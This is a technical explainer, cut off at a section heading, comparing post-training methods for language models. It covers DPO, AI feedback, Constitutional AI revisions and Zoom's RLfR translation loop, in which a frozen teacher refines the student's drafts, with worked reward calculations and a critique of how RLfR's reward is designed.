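# Training a model on a frozen teacher's edits of its own outputs, compared with static preference pairs

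## Preference pairs, AI feedback and training on a model's own outputs

Developers first pre-train a large language model to continue text from an enormous corpus, then post-train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. In one post-training method, the model being trained (the student) writes a draft, a second and usually stronger model (the teacher) edits or criticises it, and the student is updated from the result. The teacher is frozen, meaning that its weights never change during the process, and its edited version of a draft is called a refinement. The more familiar alternative trains the student on a fixed dataset of preferred and rejected answers collected beforehand. Both methods change the probabilities that the student gives to pieces of text.

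### Probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, takes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". After the first four words the model outputs 32,000 numbers that add up to one, and a good model puts a large share on "jumps". The probability of a longer text is the product of such numbers, one per token, each depending on the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens:

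$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi$ for the model itself, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. The products are tiny. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely at each step, the nine-word sentence would have a probability of about $2.84 \times 10^{-41}$. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum with one term per token.

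Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with target answers, adjusting the weights to raise the log-probability of each target token. It uses the same objective as pre-training, on a much smaller and better dataset. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that good target answers are expensive to write, that a fixed set of them does not adapt to new requirements, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness often have no single correct answer to imitate. People usually find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

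### Preference pairs and rewards

A preference pair records such a comparison: a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. When asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. That answer is more accurate, but also longer and more cautious, and the label does not show which of these qualities led to the choice. Neither answer has to come from the model that is later trained on the pair.

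Most methods turn preference labels into scores using the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of answer $y_w$ beating answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. A reward model is a network that learns these scores from many labelled pairs. It is typically a language model with its last layer changed to output a single number, the reward.

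Reinforcement learning then trains the student to write answers that earn a high reward. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the student as it stood after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the student can drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

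Picking a token is a discrete step, so the reward cannot be differentiated through the sampled text to the student's weights. Policy-gradient methods instead sample answers from the student, score them, and subtract a baseline such as the average score. They then raise the log-probability of the tokens in answers that score above the baseline and lower it for those below, in proportion to the difference. For example, if four answers score 2, 5, 5 and 8, the average is 5, so the update pushes the 8 up, pushes the 2 down with equal weight, and gives no weight to the two 5s. The update can be seen as SFT on the student's own outputs with a weight that may be negative. In the simplest version, every token in an answer gets the same weight, whether it belongs to a good phrase or a bad one. REINFORCE is the basic algorithm of this family, and the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adds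 a limit on how far one update can move the student.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the student on the pairs directly. Their starting point is that the penalised objective above has an exact solution. The best possible policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that everything adds up to one. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. But solving for the reward gives

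$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{g_w}{g_l}\right)\right], \qquad g_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad g_l = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

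Here $g_w$ is the preferred answer's probability under the student divided by its probability under the reference model, and $g_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss falls when $g_w$ grows relative to $g_l$. Each update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the student still ranks in the wrong order.

The loss therefore falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.20 and the rejected answer 0.10, and training changes these to 0.10 and 0.01. The preferred answer is now half as likely, but the loss has fallen because the rejected answer is only a tenth as likely. The remaining 0.19 of probability has moved to other answers, which the pair contains no information about.

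This is common in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that rose. In a more realistic test, they used DPO-style training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was worst for pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations in the model, and removing those pairs largely fixed the problem. This is a concern for pairs made by lightly editing an answer, since the original and the edit will tend to resemble each other.

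According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the displaced probability tends to go to outputs that were already likely under the model before DPO began. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) still describes the theory of this displacement as partial.

### Feedback from a model instead of a person

A language model can replace the human judge in this process, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a large model from Google's PaLM 2 family a text and two candidate summaries, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". Because such judges tend to favour one position, they repeated the query with the summaries in reverse order and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a much smaller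 PaLM 2 model. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the SFT baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% when the labels came from humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI labels did better on a test of harmless dialogue, where 88% of answers were rated harmless, compared with 76% for human labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. A reward model learns from answers written by an early version of the student, and it becomes less accurate as training changes the student's answers. In their direct variant, an off-the-shelf model rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Raters preferred this variant's summaries 60% of the time over those from ordinary RLAIF with a judge of the same size. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, the researcher Nathan Lambert says that AI feedback has since become the default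 in the field, although the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset.

The name RLAIF comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a project at the AI company Anthropic. Its reinforcement-learning stage, in which a model compared pairs of answers against written principles, became the famous part. But an earlier stage of the same project brought critique and revision into the training of assistants. It started from an assistant that was helpful and had no training in harmlessness:

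1. The assistant answered a prompt that somebody had designed to provoke harmful behaviour. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
2. The researchers drew one of 16 written principles at random and asked the same assistant to criticise its answer. It replied that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They asked it to rewrite the answer in the light of the criticism. The new answer advised against the hacking and mentioned the legal risk.
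4. They repeated the criticism and rewriting until each prompt had four successive revisions.
5. They used SFT to train a pre-trained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The 182,831 prompts produced roughly 730,000 revised answers. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones added less. Bai and colleagues found many of the critiques inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. The model from this stage was less harmful than the original assistant but more harmful than one trained by reinforcement learning on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The later stage, which used AI comparisons, produced a less harmful model than either, which is probably why other groups copied the comparisons and paid less attention to the revisions.

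In this early version, the assistant edited its own outputs without a stronger teacher. In the more recent *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, scores and comments on research plans written by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The comments go to another instance of Haiku that grades plans during training, so they serve to improve the grader rather than to rewrite the plans.

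### On-policy and off-policy

Someone learning to write letters in Spanish can study a book of well-written letters, or write letters and show them to a tutor. The book is off-policy because other people wrote it, and it contains none of the learner's own mistakes. Letters the learner writes this week are on-policy. Letters the learner wrote two years ago are now off-policy, because the learner makes different mistakes today.

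Language model training is on-policy when the text comes from the current student, and off-policy when it comes from another model, a person or an earlier version of the student. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its main division of the field, because it determines which situations the student practises. A student that learns only from text written by others never practises continuing from its own text, which it has to do in use.

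The text in preference pairs can differ greatly from what the student model would write. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Large, the student, assigned far lower probability to summaries from a PaLM 2 model than to its own. Pairs from a public dataset may be just as improbable for the model that trains on them. Sampling pairs from the student before training helps only at first, because the student changes with each update. Guo and colleagues therefore proposed an online version of DPO, in which the current student writes two answers at every step and a larger model picks the better one.

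### Two choices that often get merged

The methods so far differ in when the data is collected and what the teacher does, and these two choices are independent. A developer can collect the data once before training or renew it as the student changes. The teacher can select among answers or score them, write its own answer from the prompt alone, or edit what the student wrote.

Static preference pairs are collected before training, and each records which of two outputs was preferred. In the refinement loop, the teacher instead edits fresh drafts from the model during training. The clearest example is RLfR, a machine-translation method from Zoom that uses a frozen GPT-4o as the teacher (Lee, Ye and He, 2025, *RL from Teacher-Model Refinement*).

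| What the teacher does | Data collected once | Data renewed during training |
|---|---|---|
| Selects or scores an answer | Static preference pairs, as in standard DPO | Live DPO (Guo and colleagues); direct RLAIF |
| Writes its own answer | SFT on a teacher's answers | The teacher answers new prompts as training goes on |
| Edits the student's answer | A stored set of drafts and their edits | The refinement loop, as in RLfR |

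Some methods fit the table less neatly. The revisions in Constitutional AI belong in the bottom left, except that the answers being revised came from the helpful assistant and the training started from a different, pre-trained model. A developer can also score fresh drafts against fixed reference answers, which the teacher wrote earlier without seeing any draft. On-policy distillation belongs in the top right, but it scores every token, while direct RLAIF scores the whole answer. A critique is a written judgement, and it becomes an edit only when a model rewrites the draft to match it.

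The middle row also shows that renewal helps less when the teacher doesn't see the student's outputs. Such a teacher can answer new prompts, but its answers will fit the student's current mistakes no better than the old ones did.

Published comparisons often change both the age of the drafts and what the teacher does with them, or change something else as well. When Guo and colleagues compared live DPO with standard DPO, human raters clearly favoured the live version. But the standard version learned from human labels on old answers and the live version from a model's labels on new answers, so the source of the labels changed along with their timing. Comparing static pairs with the refinement loop has a bigger problem of this sort, because static pairs rely on choices between old drafts while the loop uses edits of fresh ones. If the loop does better, the cause could be the editing or simply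 the fresh drafts. Separating the two effects requires a run in which the teacher either chooses between fresh drafts or edits old ones.

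## The refinement loop, step by step

RLfR trains models to translate between English and five other languages: German, Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Japanese. Lee and colleagues first use SFT to make the student a competent translator. They then repeat a cycle in which the student drafts translations, the teacher refines each draft, a formula turns the difference between draft and refinement into a reward, and a policy-gradient step updates the student. They tested this on three students ranging from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

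The teacher's identity is not entirely clear. Slator's trade-press article *Zoom Says AI Translation Models Can Learn From Stronger Models* summarises the first version of the paper, from 29 July 2025, and names GPT-4o. A revision from 17 December 2025 still names GPT-4o in its method description, but according to its appendix, the smaller and cheaper GPT-4o-mini produced all of the teacher's outputs, including the translations for the SFT stage. The main result tables are the same in both versions, which suggests that the revision corrects the teacher's name and doesn't report new runs. The formulas, prompt and batch sizes below come from the December revision.

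### A student that already imitates the teacher

For the SFT stage, Lee and colleagues had the teacher translate text from FineFineWeb, a large collection of web pages, for all five language pairs. They trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on between 100,000 and 500,000 sentence pairs per language pair and scored its translations with COMET, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a translation. The average score rose with more data up to 400,000 pairs, where it peaked at 0.8828, and then levelled off. They therefore used 400,000 pairs to prepare every student for the loop.

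Before the first refinement, the student spends a long time copying the teacher. Lee and colleagues justify this with earlier work on reasoning models, in which reinforcement learning produced larger gains from a well-trained starting point than from a weak one. A good starting point also matters for refinement in particular, because if a draft is too poor to fix, the teacher has to write a new translation, which, like a fixed reference, is not an edit of the student's draft.

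The loop needs only source sentences. Lee and colleagues drew 5,000 for each translation direction, 50,000 in all, from the corpus they had used for SFT. Each training step uses 560, so a 400-step run over all ten directions goes through the collection four or five times. On each pass, the student writes new drafts and the teacher refines them.

### Drafts and refinements

At each step the student samples eight translations of each source sentence, which makes 4,480 drafts. The teacher receives the source sentence $x$ with one draft $\hat{y}_i$ and returns a refinement:

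$$y_i^* = \mathcal{T}(x, \hat{y}_i)$$

Eight drafts of one sentence can have eight different refinements. If one draft opens with the date and another ends with it, the teacher can leave the date where it is in both. A fixed reference has the date in only one place, so one of the drafts will lose points for a harmless choice. The teacher runs at a temperature of 0.1, so it picks its most probable token almost every time. Two refinements of the same sentence therefore differ mainly because the drafts differ rather than because of chance in the teacher's sampling.

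The argument for refinements over fixed references depends on the teacher making small changes. Lee and colleagues describe its output as "minimal yet precise corrections", and Slator calls it a "minimally edited version". Yet the prompt Lee and colleagues gave the teacher contains no request for small changes. It describes the task as "improving its quality and naturally localizing named entities" and adds four guidelines, all of which the teacher could follow while rewriting the whole sentence. The teacher should put names into the standard form in the target language, match the tone of the source, make the result natural and idiomatic, and fix awkward grammar or inconsistent wording.

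Lee and colleagues illustrate their claim with a Korean description of a Netflix series, where the refinement kept the student's structure and the fixed reference was a complete rewrite. This is some evidence that the teacher stays closer to the student's draft when it sees it. It doesn't establish that GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini makes only minimal changes, and the reward is sensitive to whether they do.

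### From a refinement to a reward

The reward is a weighted average of two parts:

$$R(\hat{y}, y^*) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\mathrm{comet}} + \alpha\,R_{\mathrm{edit}}$$

The edit part starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into its refinement. Dividing by the length of the longer text and subtracting from one gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

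$$z = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EditDist}(\hat{y}, y^*)}{\max(|\hat{y}|, |y^*|)}$$

A sentence from Lee and colleagues' evaluation makes a good test case. The English source is a question about how Jia Yingchun contributes to the overall narrative of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel. After SFT alone, the student translated it as:

贾莹春如何为《红楼梦》的整体叙述做出贡献?

The second character is wrong. Yingchun's name in the novel is 迎春, "welcome" and "spring", but the student wrote 莹, "glittering", which has the same pronunciation as 迎. Lee and colleagues don't give a teacher's refinement for this draft, so suppose that the teacher had corrected the name and left the rest:

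贾迎春如何为《红楼梦》的整体叙述做出贡献?

Counting punctuation, both texts have 21 characters, and a single substitution separates them. The similarity is $1 - 1/21$, or about 0.95. (The formula leaves open whether the lengths count characters, words or tokens. Characters are the simplest choice for Chinese, which has no spaces between words.)

Now suppose that the teacher had taken the request for natural, idiomatic language more seriously and arrived at the benchmark's own reference translation:

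贾迎春对红楼梦的整体叙述有何贡献?

This means the same thing in 17 characters. Turning the draft into it takes eight edits: one to fix the name, four to replace the phrase and the opening title mark before the novel's name, one to delete the closing title mark, and two to change the verb phrase near the end. The similarity is now $1 - 8/21$, or about 0.62. The student's draft has not changed, and its only real mistake is still the name.

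Lee and colleagues don't use $z$ directly. They compute the mean similarity and the 90th percentile, $Q_{90}$, over the current batch of drafts, and then rescale:

$$R_{\mathrm{edit}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } z < \text{mean} \\[4pt] \dfrac{z - \text{mean}}{Q_{90} - \text{mean}} & \text{if } \text{mean} \le z < Q_{90} \\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } z \ge Q_{90} \end{cases}$$

If a batch has a mean similarity of 0.70 and a 90th percentile of 0.90, a draft with a similarity of 0.80 gets an edit reward of 0.5 because it lies halfway between the two.

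The other part of the reward uses COMET, which scores the draft with the refinement standing in for a human reference. Lee and colleagues map the score linearly onto the range from −1 to 1, so a score of $c$ becomes $2c - 1$, and 0.88 becomes 0.76. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the draft above gets a total reward of $0.5 \times 0.76 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.63$. If the COMET score stays at 0.88 and only the similarity varies, the rewards are:

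| Similarity $z$ | Edit part | Total reward at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1 | −0.12 |
| 0.69 | −1 | −0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.88 |

The edit part jumps from −1 to 0 at the mean, so raising the similarity from 0.69 to 0.70, a difference of perhaps one character in a long sentence, increases the total reward by half a point. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.69, which might turn a muddle into a decent translation, has no effect. The edit part therefore gives the student no incentive to improve a terrible draft into a mediocre one, but a strong incentive to get just over the mean. Lee and colleagues describe the function as discretising the similarity scores, so the flat region is presumably deliberate, but they give no argument for placing the jump at the mean.

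In this batch, the translation of the Yingchun question gets an edit reward of 1 if the teacher corrects only the name, because 0.95 is above the 90th percentile. If the teacher rewrites the sentence, the same draft gets −1. The rescaling offers some protection against a teacher that rewrites everything heavily, because the batch mean falls along with the individual similarities and the rewards come out much the same. But if the teacher edits lightly in one sentence and freely in the next, the student gains or loses reward for something it didn't do. Instructing the teacher to change as little as possible would probably reduce this variation.

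The light edit has a different problem. A translated question that gives the wrong name for the person it is about receives the highest possible edit reward, because edit distance measures the size of a correction and not its seriousness. Dropping the word "not" from a long sentence is also a small edit. The COMET part is supposed to catch changes of meaning, and presumably does to some extent, but in the evenly weighted version it has less influence than the weights suggest. A trained student's COMET scores tend to be fairly close together near the top of the scale, whereas the edit part spreads the drafts over the full range from −1 to 1. Suppose one draft has a COMET score of 0.92 and a similarity of 0.69, and another has 0.82 and 0.71. The first is much better by COMET, but its total reward is −0.08, while the second draft's is about 0.35.

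Because the thresholds move, the edit part of the reward is also relative. A draft scores higher when it is closer to its refinement than other drafts in the batch are to theirs. If training brought every draft 0.05 closer to its refinement, the mean and the 90th percentile would also rise by 0.05, and each draft's edit reward would stay the same.

Lee and colleagues tried three settings: $\alpha = 1$, which uses only the edit part, $\alpha = 0$, which uses only COMET, and an even mixture of the two. In their comparison of RLfR with DPO and fixed references, the RLfR scores match those of the $\alpha = 0$ variant, so edit distance apparently played no part in the main comparison, although the abstract presents it as one of two complementary signals. In that setting, the refinement serves only as the reference text for COMET, and the jump at the mean doesn't arise.

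### From rewards to an update

The last step of the cycle adapts *REINFORCE++*, a simplified relative of PPO that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed to avoid the need for a critic. In PPO, the critic is a second network that learns to predict how much reward the student can expect at each point in an answer. PPO compares the actual reward with this prediction, and the difference, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers each token's probability. A critic takes a lot of memory and computation, so several newer algorithms estimate the advantage from the rewards alone.

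The best known of these is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards. Hu and colleagues object to the division. Groups are small, often four or eight answers, so the standard deviation is a noisy estimate. It also shrinks towards zero when the answers are about equally good. Suppose four answers score 0.500, 0.501, 0.500 and 0.501. After the division, the better two get an advantage of about 1 and the worse two about −1, the same as if the scores had been 0, 1, 0 and 1. A well-trained student's eight translations of a short sentence will often be nearly identical, so this could easily happen in RLfR.

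REINFORCE++ instead computes one mean and one standard deviation over the whole batch, typically a thousand answers or more. In a small test of overfitting, Hu and colleagues trained a model on 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested it on the 2025 questions. With GRPO, the model solved 95% of the training questions and none of the new ones. With REINFORCE++, it solved 71% of the training questions and 2.5% of the new ones on a single attempt, or 40% with sixteen attempts. Thirty questions is an extreme case, and on a general chat benchmark the two algorithms scored almost the same, 46.7 for REINFORCE++ and 46.8 for GRPO, though REINFORCE++ used one answer per prompt and GRPO used four.

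In RLfR, the advantage of the token at position $t$ in draft $i$ is the draft's reward minus a penalty:

$$A_{i,t} = R_i - \beta \sum_{j=t}^{T_i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{i,<j}, x_i)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{i,<j}, x_i)\big)$$

Here $T_i$ is the draft's length, $\hat{y}_{i,<j}$ is the part of the draft before position $j$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward $R_i$ is the same for every token. The penalty at position $t$ sums the divergence from $t$ to the end of the draft, so it is slightly larger for early tokens than for late ones.

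The choice of $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ in this formula is odd. The usual penalty, described in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, is for moving away from a reference model, and Hu and colleagues use the model from the start of reinforcement learning as that reference. Lee and colleagues also call $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ a reference policy, but they define it as a snapshot of the student from just before the latest update. Taken literally, their formula penalizes large changes in each update but not the student's total drift from the translator that SFT produced. This may be a notation error, since the rest of the algorithm follows REINFORCE++ closely.

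The next step is to normalise over all the tokens in the batch, with mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{A_{i,t} - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

If the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.40, and we ignore the penalty, the draft with a reward of 0.63 has an advantage of about 0.58, so the update makes its tokens more likely. A draft on the plateau below the mean similarity, with a reward of −0.12, has an advantage of −1.3, so the update makes its tokens less likely.

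Sharing one mean across the batch adds noise to the updates when sentences differ in difficulty. Suppose the two drafts of an easy sentence score 0.8 and 0.9, and the two drafts of a hard sentence score 0.1 and 0.3. The average of all four is 0.525, so the update pushes up both easy drafts, including the worse one, and pushes down both hard drafts, including the better one. Over many samples, a push that applies equally to every possible draft of a sentence cancels out on average, but with eight drafts the cancellation is incomplete. Hu and colleagues describe a second variant of REINFORCE++ that subtracts each group's own average before normalising over the batch. In the example, it would give the better draft of each sentence a positive number and the worse one a negative number. RLfR samples drafts in groups of eight, so it could have used this variant, but its formulas are those of the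 plain version. Lee and colleagues say that sampling several drafts reduces the variance of the updates, and subtracting the group average would probably have reduced it further.

A last safeguard limits how far any token can move. Write $p_{i,t}$ for the probability that the current student gives to token $t$ of draft $i$, and $q_{i,t}$ for the snapshot's probability of the same token. The algorithm divides the first by the second and restricts this ratio to a narrow band around 1:

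$$w_{i,t} = \hat{A}_{i,t} \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{p_{i,t}}{q_{i,t}},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token whose probability has grown from 0.30 to 0.45 has a ratio of 1.5, which the algorithm caps at 1.2. An advantage of 0.58 then gives a weight of about 0.7. PPO stops raising the token's probability once the ratio passes the limit, whereas Lee and colleagues' formula keeps raising it with a capped weight. The ratio and the penalty matter only when the student makes several updates from one batch of drafts, as it does in Hu and colleagues' algorithm. On the first update, the student and the snapshot are identical, so the ratio is 1 and the penalty is zero.

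The student's weights then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_{i,t}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. After the update, the student samples new drafts from the next 560 sentences.

### The refinement's words stay out of the loss

Every probability in the last formula belongs to a token of the draft $\hat{y}$. The algorithm reduces the teacher's full corrected sentence, $y^*$, to the number $R_i$ and discards the text. SFT on $y^*$ would directly raise the probability of the teacher's words, whereas RLfR can only raise or lower the probability of words the student has already produced.

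For the Yingchun question, the student therefore never trains on the correct character 迎 unless one of its own drafts contains it. If the teacher makes the light edit, the draft with the wrong name earns a high reward and becomes more likely. If the teacher rewrites the sentence, the draft earns a low reward and all of its tokens become less likely, including the correct ones. The probability taken from 莹 then goes to other characters, and as in DPO, nothing in the loss directs it to 迎. If the student gives 迎 a 1% chance, a set of eight drafts will include it about 8% of the time, and the reward can then favour that draft over the others. If the student gives it practically no chance, the teacher could correct the name at every step without the student learning it.

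Lee and colleagues' result for this sentence is consistent with that. The student trained with RLfR wrote a third version of the name, 贾英春, with a character meaning "heroic". Lee and colleagues defend it as faithful to the sound and natural in modern usage. But a person in a novel has a fixed name, and 英 doesn't match the tone of 迎, though the earlier wrong character did. This example comes from the evaluation, not from training, so it can't show what the teacher's edits did to this name. The student did move from one wrong character to another, as one would expect from training that penalises errors without supplying corrections.

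A draft that the teacher returns unchanged always gets the full edit reward, whatever the rest of the batch looks like, because the edit distance is zero and the similarity is 1. The COMET part will normally be high as well, since the draft and its reference are the same text. The reward therefore favors drafts that the teacher would leave alone, and many different translations of a sentence may qualify. Lee and colleagues describe the student as learning to emulate the teacher, but the student doesn't have to translate as the teacher would, which gives it more freedom than copying a reference does. However, if the teacher misses an error and returns the draft unchanged, that draft gets the same edit reward as a flawless one, and the update makes both more likely.

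## Turning a teacher's edit or critique into an update

RLfR turns each refinement into a single number and discards its text. A developer could instead use the refinement as a target for SFT, or pair it with the student's draft for DPO. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare these options for logs in which users edit a writing or coding assistant's drafts before using them. Users make these edits for their own purposes, so the developer doesn't have to pay for them. The mathematics is the same when the editor is a frozen model, and Misra and colleagues used one in their experiments.

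### Three uses of one edit

Each entry in the log consists of a prompt $x_i$, the student's draft $y_i$ and the edited version $y_i'$. With $n$ entries, SFT on the edits maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i' \mid x_i)$$

This formula doesn't include the draft, so SFT, unlike RLfR, can teach the student words that none of its drafts contain, such as the correct character 迎 in Jia Yingchun's name.

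SFT treats the edited version as a good answer, but a busy user may fix one problem and leave others. DPO assumes only that the edited version $y_i'$ is better than the draft $y_i$. Its standard loss is used with $y_i'$ as the preferred answer and $y_i$ as the rejected one.

In ordinary preference data, the two answers are usually independent samples. Here the teacher edits the first answer to produce the second, so the two may share most of their words. This overlap makes DPO more likely to lower the probability of both, as Razin and colleagues found.

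The third option is to train the student to keep the edit size $c_i$ small. The log contains edit sizes only for old drafts, so the developer first fits a model $f$ to predict the edit size for a new draft, by minimising the squared error $(f(x_i, y_i) - c_i)^2$ over the log. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the student to write drafts with a small predicted edit size, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

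The cost model may be wrong about drafts unlike those in the log, and the search will then find drafts whose cost it underestimates. Misra and colleagues therefore analyse a pessimistic version, which considers every cost function that fits the log about equally well and uses the highest cost that any of them predicts. Computing that maximum is impractical for a language model. RLfR needs no cost model because the teacher edits every new draft, but this means running the teacher throughout training.

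### What each use requires

To compare the methods, Misra and colleagues define an ideal policy that balances a low expected edit cost $c(x,y)$ against staying close to the untrained student. It has the same form as the optimum from which DPO is derived, with cost in place of reward:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(-\frac{c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

They also need an assumption about how users edit. Write $q(y' \mid x, y)$ for the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$. Their "balance equation" is

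$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal policy gives one email a probability of 0.3 and another 0.1, users must turn the worse email into the better one three times as often as they do the reverse. Misra and colleagues also assume that a user looking at any draft goes straight to the best answer with probability at least $\gamma$. Thorough editors have a high $\gamma$, and editors who fix one thing at a time have a low one.

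The balance equation justifies using DPO on edits. Suppose a log entry contains emails A and B, and we know that one is the student's draft and the other is the user's edit of it, but not which is which. Under the balance equation, the probability that B is the edited version follows a Bradley–Terry model, as DPO requires, where an email's score is minus its expected edit cost divided by $\beta$.

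The equation suits edits by many different users better than edits by a frozen model. A teacher running at a temperature near zero, as in RLfR, turns a given draft into the same refinement almost every time and hardly ever makes the reverse change. The left side of the equation is then very large, so the equation holds only if the ideal policy almost never writes the draft, which is a strong claim about a draft with one wrong character.

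With these assumptions, Misra and colleagues prove a guarantee for each method. For SFT, the student's shortfall from the ideal policy has a part that shrinks as the log grows and a part that doesn't. The permanent part is at most roughly proportional to $1-\gamma$ times the distance between the untrained student and the ideal policy. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, about a tenth of that distance can remain, and if $\gamma$ is 0.1, about nine tenths can. This is because SFT learns to write what users produce after one round of editing. If they fix only one problem per draft, a million edits will teach the student to write drafts with one problem fewer. (New rounds of drafting and editing would shrink the distance again, but a fixed log provides only one round.)

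The guarantee for DPO has no error term that remains however many edits are collected, and it doesn't depend on $\gamma$, since a small improvement still shows which direction is better. It does require coverage. If every draft and edit in the log is formal prose, DPO can fit the log perfectly and still be badly wrong about bullet points. Misra and colleagues measure coverage with a constant that compares a policy's errors on the pairs it would itself generate with its errors on pairs like those in the log. If the constant is ten times as large, the guarantee requires ten times as many edits. The number of edits required also rises steeply with how far the trained student may move from the untrained one, because $\sigma$ flattens when two scores are far apart, and a pair on the flat part contains little information.

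Reinforcement learning doesn't need the balance equation, but its guarantee has two other requirements. First, the untrained student must already write the ideal policy's answers reasonably often. The relevant constant is the average of $(\pi_\star/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^2$ over the untrained student's answers. If the ideal policy writes some answer half the time and the untrained student writes it 1% of the time, the ratio is 50, and this answer alone adds $0.01 \times 50^2 = 25$ to the constant. Second, the cost function must be easy to learn. A cost function that depends on a few features, such as length and the number of headings, takes many fewer examples to learn than one that depends on whether the recipient will find the third paragraph condescending.

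These are upper bounds on the data needed, and nobody can measure most of their constants for a real language model. They are more useful for predicting when each method will perform poorly than for choosing a dataset size.

### An experiment with hidden preferences

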